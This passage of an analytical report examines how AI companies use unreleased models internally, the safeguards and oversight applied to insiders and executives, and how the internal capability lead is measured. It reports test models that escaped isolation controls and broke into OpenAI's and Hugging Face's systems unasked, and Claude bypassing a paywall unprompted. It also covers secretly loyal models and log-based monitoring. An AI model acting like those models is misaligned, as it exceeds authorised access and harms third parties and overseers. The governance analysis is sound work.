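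The survey also asked which safeguards companies require for broad internal deployment. The options included filters against misuse, temporary access to helpful-only models for staff who apply with a legitimate research need, keeping records of all use for at least 30 days, and analysing all internal use for abnormal activity. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer. Two companies said they restricted access to helpful-only models as described, and that one also used misuse filters while the other also kept records. A fourth reply described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. No company selected analysis of all internal use.

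One company said that outside safety tests came before broad internal deployment, and another said that they came after. A third said that situational awareness, scheming and cyber offence were the only areas in which all the tests came before deployment.

These are companies' descriptions of themselves, and they predate most of the changes of 2026. The survey's questions also covered only broad deployment, so a company could answer every one truthfully while giving three executives an untested model. A repeat survey should cover narrow access as well.

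### How safeguards loosen inside a company

A researcher with permission to use a helpful-only version of a model can get answers that a customer could get only by jailbreaking the public version. The helpful-only version exists for good reasons, but a rule about it should specify who can use it, for what, and until when.

A helpful-only model can still run behind filters, with every request recorded, because refusals are part of the trained model while filters and records belong to the software around it. A biologist testing for weapons knowledge may need both the refusals and the filters removed. It is hard to think of a test that also requires turning off the records, so an exception to record-keeping deserves much more suspicion.

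Relaxing safeguards for internal use can harm people outside the company even if it never releases the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The tests had a legitimate purpose, and the people running them presumably had permission, but the models got round the isolation controls that were supposed to make up for the reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

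Records help only if someone reviews them, whether that is a manager, a security team or another AI model. If a senior person's records go only to people who work for them, that person is supervised much less closely than ordinary staff. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, which makes it fairly clear what happens when an AI agent misbehaves. It would be useful to know whether those teams could also pause a task that the chief executive had started.

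### Limits built into the model

A model can also refuse its own developer. In January 2026 Anthropic published the constitution it uses in training Claude, which describes how the model should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to trust the company more than it trusts customers, but not to do whatever the company asks. Claude should refuse if Anthropic requests something seriously unethical, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

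Claude may object to Anthropic's requests, but it shouldn't deceive the company or sabotage its work, and it should stop if the company's official processes tell it to. If it has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is bypassing those processes, for example by training it without authorisation, it should stop helping. This should be useful against a rogue employee, but less so against executives who control the official processes, because the model then has to recognise that a properly authorised request is wrong.

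The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution. This leaves some doubt about whether it covers models that are never generally released, which matter most here. Mythos 5 is an easier case because it shares Fable 5's weights, so whatever training put into one is also in the other. A helpful-only version can't offer much protection of this kind, whether or not the constitution covers it, because it is meant to follow instructions that the normal model would refuse.

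Forethought imagines how such a limit could end up too weak without anyone planning it. An AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then obey instructions that are legal but unethical, possibly including one to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to someone.

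Whoever controls training can remove a limit that training put there, so a constitution needs a check on the training itself. Anthropic plans to keep logs and search them for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution. The search might reveal a secret change to the model, provided that the people who made the change can't also edit the logs or choose who reads them.

### The case for looser rules inside

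Developers have good reasons not to apply every external limit to staff. A company knows who its employees are, has checked their backgrounds and can see what they do on its machines, which it can't do for millions of customers. Some employees also have to make models do dangerous things, to test them or to collect examples of what a filter should block. If a safety team worked under the same limits as the public, the company would know less about its own models, and the public would probably be less safe.

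But these arguments apply to particular people doing particular jobs. They support giving a named biologist a helpful-only model for a month, with records kept, but not giving every engineer that model indefinitely. They provide almost no support for giving it to executives, who don't usually run the tests.

Vetting is also less effective for top executives. A manager can remove an ordinary employee's access for misusing a model, but everyone who could remove the chief executive's access may be a subordinate. Forethought's account of how a small group might take power lists executives among the people most likely to try, so a rule that covers everyone except them misses a large part of the problem.

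An emergency may leave no time to ask a committee, which is a reason to let executives make exceptions, but not to let them do it secretly. A rule could allow an immediate exception if a second person agrees to it and the board finds out the next day.

Internal auditors could check whether such a rule works, since they report to the board and should be able to see what outsiders can't. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors look at who can use unreleased models and who can override a safety decision. It rates audits of how a company makes decisions as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves, and the findings stay valid for longer because decision-making rules change slowly. It also found little evidence that checks at AI companies covered whether the companies followed their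 own safety frameworks. Anthropic now promises an outside review of this about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not the quality of the decisions.

### Forethought's rules for leaders

Forethought recommends that developers forbid their AI systems from helping with coups, both in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in contracts with governments. It says the systems should follow the law, and that those that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get around security or build secret loyalties into models. It also recommends that several independent groups test whether the models follow these rules, and that auditors look for hidden loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that trains them.

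Its most direct proposal about leaders is that protections against unauthorised use of models without guardrails should be "robust against senior executives". Most security aims to stop thieves and careless staff, and assumes that senior executives can be trusted. Anthropic described one suitable method in its non-binding security plans of October 2024. Anyone who wanted access to model weights would have to give a reason and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. For this to work against a chief executive, the approver would have to be someone the chief executive can't dismiss or replace for saying no.

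Forethought also wants companies to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and to give several independent groups access to those capabilities. This is meant to reduce what a leader could gain by evading the internal rules.

Forethought accepts that a leader powerful enough to be dangerous could abolish many of the rules. But it argues that no single leader can remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service, and that rules are harder to abolish once they work smoothly and people are convinced of their value. Leaders might also consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. This is speculative, but it is a good reason to adopt the rules early, while even leaders don't know who might end up wanting to break them.

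### The comparison filled in for Anthropic

Anthropic is a convenient example because it publishes so much. The tables below use its July 2026 policy and what it has disclosed about the Mythos and Fable models. "Not stated" means the policy contains no public answer, though a Risk Report may contain one for a particular model.

| Limit on customers | Counterpart for insiders | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
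| Filters on biology and chemistry | Testers can use helpful-only versions | Who approves this and when it ends; whether other staff have filters |
| Cybersecurity filter, with Mythos available to vetted organisations | Not stated | Whether staff need similar vetting |
| Filter on frontier AI development | No ban, since this is Anthropic's own work; planned logs of critical development | Who reads the logs |
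| Usage policy | Recommended for the industry at the automated-research threshold | Whether Anthropic has an internal one that binds its chief executive |
| No use before release | 24-hour review before widespread staff use of Mythos Preview | Whether every new model gets a review |

The policy's answers to the four questions vary more between groups of insiders than between limits.

| Group | Who can grant exceptions | Who finds out | After a breach |
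|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Not stated | The officer responsible for the policy or another executive; the board gets quarterly updates | Investigation and proportionate corrective action |
| Researchers with special access | Not stated | As for ordinary staff | As for ordinary staff |
| Executives | The chief executive and the responsible officer approve Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, after approval | As for staff; a board member must be able to receive reports about the responsible officer, but the policy has no such rule for the chief executive |
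| AI agents | The chief executive and the responsible officer, through the same approvals | The public, if Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks | Not stated |

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being just as risky. Otherwise, two people make the decision, and the board and the Trust learn of it afterward. At least 200 employees see the full report, which makes it harder to mislead everyone but doesn't give those employees the power to stop a decision.

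Anthropic could disclose several of the missing details without helping a competitor or a thief. It could say whether the chief executive's use of unreleased models is logged, whether anyone outside the chief executive's control reads those logs, and how many people can use a helpful-only version of its best model.

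## Measuring the internal lead and its trend

Comparing the rules doesn't show how much better the insiders' model is or whether the difference is growing. On a chart of test scores over time, one line can track the best model in use inside the company and another the best model available to outsiders. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lead in time, and the vertical distance is the lead in capability.

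The lead in time is easier to measure because it takes only two dates. The lead in capability is closer to what people worry about, but measuring it requires running the same tests on both models, which usually only the developer can do.

### What to count

Anyone measuring the internal lead has to decide when insiders "have" a model. Staff began using Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026, but some researchers may have tried snapshots before that. The date of widespread use is easier to find and better for judging how much a model helps the company as a whole. Someone worried about a chief executive with a private model needs the date of first use, because most staff might never get that model.

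Deciding when outsiders have a model is just as hard. The Project Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in April, and the general public never did. The partners could see what the model could do, which provided some check on Anthropic. But they could use it only for cybersecurity, so it would be odd to say that the lead had disappeared. It makes more sense to record the dates of both limited and general access than to choose one.

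The choice of benchmark can determine whether a lead in capability is visible. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's public index, which combines 37 benchmarks. Anthropic, using its own index, put the same model 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models.

Anyone measuring the lead must also decide how much computing each side may use per task, since models often do better when they work longer. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of Model 4, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model read an average of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task on ordinary benchmarks and 10 million on coding tasks, and the report suggests that more tokens would have raised its scores further. Customers who pay per token might use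 far fewer.

Giving both sides the same compute budget shows which model is better, but finding out who can get more done requires giving each side the budget it would really have. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. That is a loose guess, but even if the true figure is far lower, a company could stay well ahead of its customers on the day it releases the same model it uses internally.

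### What a point of AECI means

AECI was developed from the public index built by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary, the public index uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different exam papers.

The method gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. In a common form, it assumes that the share of a benchmark's questions a model gets right is about

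1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half the questions right. The slope determines how quickly the share of correct answers rises as ability increases. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. It can compare two models that never took the same test if scores from enough other models link their tests.

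Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero and the size of a point are conventions, as on a temperature scale. A model that scores 180 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 90. Suppose, for illustration, that a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per point. A model 5 points better than another then has about 1.65 times the odds of getting a question right. If the weaker model gets 50% right, the better one gets about 62%, but if the weaker one gets 95% right, the better one gets only about 97%. The same 5-point difference is therefore harder to detect near the top of the benchmark's range, where a few badly written questions could hide it.

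Anthropic's index, AECI, copies Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. An outsider therefore can't measure an unreleased Anthropic model's lead over a rival by subtracting the rival's score on the public index from the Anthropic model's AECI score.

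A point is easier to interpret when converted into the time it takes to gain one. 新智元 reports that before October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year, or one point every 24 days or so. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, or one point in less than 13 days.

### The snapshot chart and Brinton's average

A chart in METR's November assessment of Anthropic allows a direct comparison of AECI scores for the company's public models and its internal snapshots, including models it had never disclosed. The scores depend on Anthropic's own data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

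Model 4, which finished training in September or October 2026, scored 178.6, the highest score 新智元 reports from the assessment. Opus 5.5, a released model, scored 174.5, or 4.1 points lower, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5, or 6.1 points lower. 新智元 calls both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 public, but only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly.

These are differences between single models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 LessWrong post, Brinton used the chart to estimate the average lead over a longer period. The daily gap between internal and publicly available capability averaged about 5 points from late February, when staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when Model 4 appears on the chart.

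The chart dates each internal snapshot to the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so this calculation leaves out any earlier use by a smaller group. At 29 points a year, moving every internal date two weeks earlier would add about 1.1 points to the average. The chart also compares Anthropic's internal models only with its own public ones. If a rival sold a better model than Anthropic's best public one on some of those days, the lead over outsiders was smaller than Brinton's figure.

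Counting partners as outsiders would matter more. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for the 63 days between its announcement and the release of Fable 5. If the lead on those days was about 5 points over the public and zero over the partners, the average for the whole period would fall to about 3.5. That figure is probably too low, because staff may well have had early versions of the next model by then.

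Brinton's average rises to 5.4 when it includes the suspension of Fable 5, which began on June 12. Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, reported that users would regain access on July 1. The higher figure counts the public as without Fable for those 19 days while Anthropic's staff kept their best model, whereas the main figure counts Fable as available throughout.

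A 0.4-point rise in an average over about 215 days means the gap was about 4.5 points larger on each of the 19 days, which is a plausible difference between Fable 5 and the older model that customers had to fall back on. The higher figure better measures what outsiders could use. The main figure is fairer for judging Anthropic's own decisions, since the company didn't choose the suspension.

Brinton's lowest figure is 4.5 points, compared with 5 in the main calculation. The average falls only if we assume that outsiders had a better model on some days, or that insiders had a worse one. Closing a 5-point gap for about three weeks would be enough to lower the average by half a point. A two-week disagreement about when staff got each model would therefore matter more than Brinton's choice between 4.5 and 5.

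### From points to months

Dividing the lead by the yearly growth in AECI, and then multiplying by 12, turns points into months.

| Average lead | At the old pace (15 points a year) | At the new pace (29 points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 3.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 points | 4.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 5.4 points | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |

Anthropic's staff were thus about two months ahead of the public on average at the current pace of progress, or about four months ahead at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025. A lead given in months is ambiguous unless the pace used to calculate it is also given.

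If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, a three-month release delay leaves outsiders behind by as much progress as used to take 5.7 months (3 × 1.9). The gap is then about 7.3 AECI points, compared with 3.8 at the old pace.

The ratio of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the three months would equal 4.5 to 8.4 months at the old pace. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, which would make the three months equal to 4.2. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

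The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, compares two of Anthropic's calculations. Starting the new trend at Opus 4.5 makes growth about 1.9 times as fast as before. Starting it at the next model, Opus 4.6, makes growth 4.3 times as fast, because the trend then rests largely on one big jump. On the second calculation, a three-month delay would equal more than a year of progress at the earlier pace, which is hard to believe on so little data.

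Anthropic suggested in August that the jump might have been a one-off gain from new tools and testing methods. According to 新智元, METR checked this by fitting two forecasts to the models up to Mythos 5, one assuming a single step up and the other lasting faster growth. It then compared both with the scores of four later models. The faster-growth forecast did better in 81% of the statistical samples and was off by 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for the single-step forecast. Four models are not many, but the result makes it more likely that a delay of the same length leaves outsiders further behind than it used to.

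Three of those four models were unreleased, so outsiders working only from public models couldn't have run the same test. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would be consistent with Mythos being a single jump and progress otherwise continuing at its usual speed.

### Delays for named models

Delays calculated from known dates are a useful check on estimates of the internal lead because they don't depend on any index. But there are few of them, and they don't all measure the same thing.

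| Model | Insiders had it | Outsiders got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | About September 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, for partners | Widespread staff use, February 24, 2026 | Announcement and Glasswing access, April 7 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, for the public | Widespread staff use, February 24, 2026 | Never; its successor Fable 5 came out on June 9 | 105 days until the successor |

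The 42 days are a minimum, because anyone who used an earlier snapshot had a longer head start. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe Mythos Preview as available inside Anthropic for "at least six weeks" before its announcement, and widespread staff use began exactly six weeks before the announcement.

For the general public, 105 days is the more relevant figure, if Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview. At 29 points a year, 105 days of progress is about 8 points. *Over eight months of progress in two* reads scores off Anthropic's AECI chart of about 161 for Mythos Preview and 153 for Opus 4.6, which is also a difference of about 8 points. The agreement is partly luck, since the early version that staff got in February may have scored lower than the finished model.

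OpenAI's six-month delay was nearly twice as long as Anthropic's 105 days, but this doesn't show that OpenAI waits longer. The two cases are more than three years apart, and the six months count from when OpenAI had GPT-4, which may not be when most of its staff could use it. The shorter delay may also have left the public further behind. If OpenAI's pace in 2022 was like Anthropic's old pace, it progressed about 7.5 points in six months, slightly less than Anthropic did in the 105 days in 2026.

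Recent dates for OpenAI don't settle the comparison. Astra was developed enough for the company to assess its risks by August 7, 2026, but this doesn't show when employees started using it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, but these are the dates of METR's reports and don't show when staff first used either model.

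Mills's sources describe powerful unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so there is good reason to think OpenAI has an internal lead too. METR's snapshot chart covers only Anthropic, so the lead it shows is not evidence that Anthropic holds back more than its rivals, since Anthropic may just have let an evaluator see more.

### How the numbers mislead

The lead changes in jumps, rising on the day staff get a better model and falling on the day the public gets one. If staff had nothing better than Opus 4.6 until February 24, Anthropic's lead over its customers went from zero to perhaps 8 points that day. In late September, Model 4 was about 6 points ahead of Mythos 5.1 but only about 4 ahead of Opus 5.5. The measured trend therefore depends on the start date. By the end of September, the lead could be reported as having grown from zero to about 4 points since February 23, or as having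 halved since February 24.

An average over many days, like Brinton's, is much better than a comparison of two dates, but it still depends on where the period begins and ends. Brinton's period opens with a large upward jump, and including January might lower the average. More importantly, a single average of the lead's size can't show whether the lead was growing.

A company can also appear to close the gap by releasing a weaker version of its model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a chart that plots the score of those weights would show the gap closing on June 9. But when Fable's filters sent a request about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, the customer got a model hardly different from what was available before the release. The gap did narrow for most other work.

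A single score hides this difference. Testers could show it by running the benchmarks on the product customers get, with the filters on, and calculating a separate lead for each subject. The lead in capabilities research should be reported separately because only that lead can compound.

Missing snapshots cause the opposite error, making the lead look too small. 新智元 lists four unreleased models from METR's appendix, one that finished training in 2022 and three that finished between July and October 2026. There may be none from the years between because Anthropic released every important model from that period, or because outsiders haven't heard of the ones it kept. If disclosure improves, the lead will appear to grow even if it hasn't.

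Code names make it harder to fill these gaps. An observer can't calculate how long the public waited for Model 3 without knowing which product, if any, it became. Some of 新智元's online sources guess that it is a rumoured "Mythos 5.5", but that isn't reliable enough to date a release.

Finally, the benchmarks are becoming less useful for comparing frontier models. Model 4 got more than half the answers right on each of the 15 benchmarks it took, whereas Opus 4.6 scored below half on quite a few nine months earlier. METR found that three of the 15 had broken or unusually hard questions, and removing those three raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points, to 179.7. That increase is more than a quarter of Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5, although a fair comparison would remove the same benchmarks for both models.

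In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the best internal model is the first to reach the maximum score on a benchmark, the measured lead can shrink while the real lead grows.

### What would establish a trend

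A convincing record of the internal lead over time would need four dates for every important model, including models the company never releases: first staff use, use by most staff, first partner access and general release. It would also need a score for each model on the same benchmarks with the same computing budget. When testers replace a benchmark that is no longer useful, they should rescore the older models on the new one, or the switch may produce a false change in the measured lead.

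With these records, an observer could calculate the lead for every day and average it over each full release cycle, from one general release of a better model to the next. This removes most of the effect of the jumps. The observer should measure the lead against both the developer's own best public model and the best public model from any company. They should also report it in both days and points, because if progress speeds up while a company's delay stays constant, its lead will grow only in points.

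An observer should want at least four complete cycles, each with a higher average than the last, before saying on this evidence alone that the lead is growing. If there were no trend and the cycle averages varied at random, three in a row would be in rising order one time in six, four one time in 24, and five one time in 120. A large rise could be convincing sooner if measurement error were small, but AECI's errors are currently too large compared with the leads it measures.

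A better test would copy METR's check on the faster growth in AECI. The observer would write down two predictions for the next few models in advance, one assuming a stable lead and the other a growing lead, and then see which comes closer. This would prevent anyone from choosing the starting date after seeing the scores.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, four cycles would take well under a year, but the series would be of little use if the company stopped disclosing its internal snapshots halfway through.

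## Finding out what insiders do with unreleased models

Suppose two companies each have a model two months ahead of anything outsiders can use. One spends those months looking for faults in the model, and the other uses it to help design a successor. Their leads look the same on a chart of test scores, but only the second company is using its lead to extend it.

What insiders use a model for also affects who could be harmed. Using a model to repair a company's payroll software threatens no one outside the company, but the same model could help the chief executive plan a campaign against a regulator.

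### Sorting the uses

A practical way to sort internal uses is to ask where the model's output ends up.

| Use | Where the output goes | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Test results and safeguards | Little; it may delay release |
| Ordinary productivity | The company's products and daily work | Small |
| Capabilities research | The next model | Can make it compound |
| Commercial advantage | Competition with customers or rivals | Indirect, through money |
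| Political or security uses | Governments, elections, cyberattack or defence | Little, but turns a lead into power |

**Safety testing** is easy to document because developers publish system cards partly to show that they did it. There is also public evidence of safety research. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its own models, describes giving Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0%, no better than the weak supervisor, to 100%, as good as the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

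Anthropic also gives many examples of ordinary productivity. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic also openly uses its models for **capabilities research**. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. This debugging counts as capabilities research because the jobs were training models. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Mythos Preview, which never went on general release, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it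 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speedup on a real training run.

The evidence that developers gain a commercial advantage from their internal use of AI models is indirect. Google keeps a coding assistant for its own engineers, and Anthropic's filter on frontier AI development stops customers from using Fable for work that Anthropic does itself. Both practices could give a company an edge over rivals, but neither is evidence that staff have used an unreleased model to take business from a customer, for example by copying a product the customer built on an older model.

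The public evidence on security uses is mostly about defence. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and that patching them became the bottleneck. A list of such flaws would be useful to attackers until they are patched, so it matters who can see it.

Anthropic's account contains no example of political use. The closest incident, which Bot Mutiny mentions, is one in which Claude got round a paywall without being asked to and downloaded Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project. The fault was in the model's behaviour, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had a political aim. An executive's private conversation with a model about a pending law would leave no trace outside the company, so the lack of public examples is very weak evidence that political use doesn't happen.

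### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about capabilities research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR asked whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. METR wasn't looking for commercial or political uses.

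METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but did receive free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR's own list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes:

- measures of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks
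- the computing power that went into each kind of training
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would score

METR also saw data on headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance to. METR therefore studied Anthropic's records of the models rather than testing the models directly.

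Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is that AECI grew at 1.9 times its earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative analyses, which gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, fitted the data about equally well, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval. Including every developer's models lowers the ratio to 1.4, and a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later growth look more impressive than it was.

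METR's informed guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other explanations were harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas, which might be how AI contributes to the speedup.

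AI at Anthropic was still mostly helping people. METR's understanding was that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### What Anthropic kept out of the assessment

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would show outside observers how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and the details of bottlenecks would help them judge whether the speedup could continue.

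Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right. But METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so publishing everything might not settle the argument.

Another omission is more relevant to what insiders use the models for. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

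This is disappointing because Anthropic itself had argued for measuring the use of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes tracking three things: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. It includes a snapshot of each from inside Anthropic and says that outside evaluators will monitor them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A breakdown by purpose, checked by an outsider, would reveal more about what insiders are doing than any number of anecdotes, though a company could still label an experiment "safety" when it also helped make models more capable.

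Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and rivals could use them to speed up their own research. This is plausible for training methods, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the percentage of compute that goes to safety. Anthropic may have had another reason for dropping that check.

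### Two versions of the August Risk Report

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering February to July. METR also read a private version, which makes it possible to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote for insiders.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. Brinsa quotes the company's claim that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

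Anthropic was less definite in private, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who read only the public sentence could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3.

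The difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is one way a model can cross the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

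Anthropic's wording has some merit, because the company was comparing research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's headline figure compares the present with the past. By METR's central estimates for October, progress ran at 2 times its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. That means AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), which is still below 2. But Anthropic's private estimate was higher than that, and the company left its doubts out of the public sentence.

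Anthropic also published bad news. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and therefore gave a worse rating to its handling of known chemical and biological threats. It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the new information alarming and was grateful that Anthropic had revealed things it didn't have to.

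METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In May, it found that the corresponding section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey that Anthropic relied on weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to automate it.

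METR's review of another part of the August report went more smoothly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, although it could have vetoed it entirely. The review was lighter than the autumn assessment, so the comparison isn't exact, but Anthropic seems much more guarded about the speed of its research than about its models' misbehavior.

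### Mathematics from unreleased models

Companies have also shown what their unreleased models can do by publishing the results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

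Mathematics is unusually good evidence because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model or any trust in the company. The results therefore set a firm minimum for what the internal models can do. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so OpenAI wasn't presenting one lucky success after months of work on one question.

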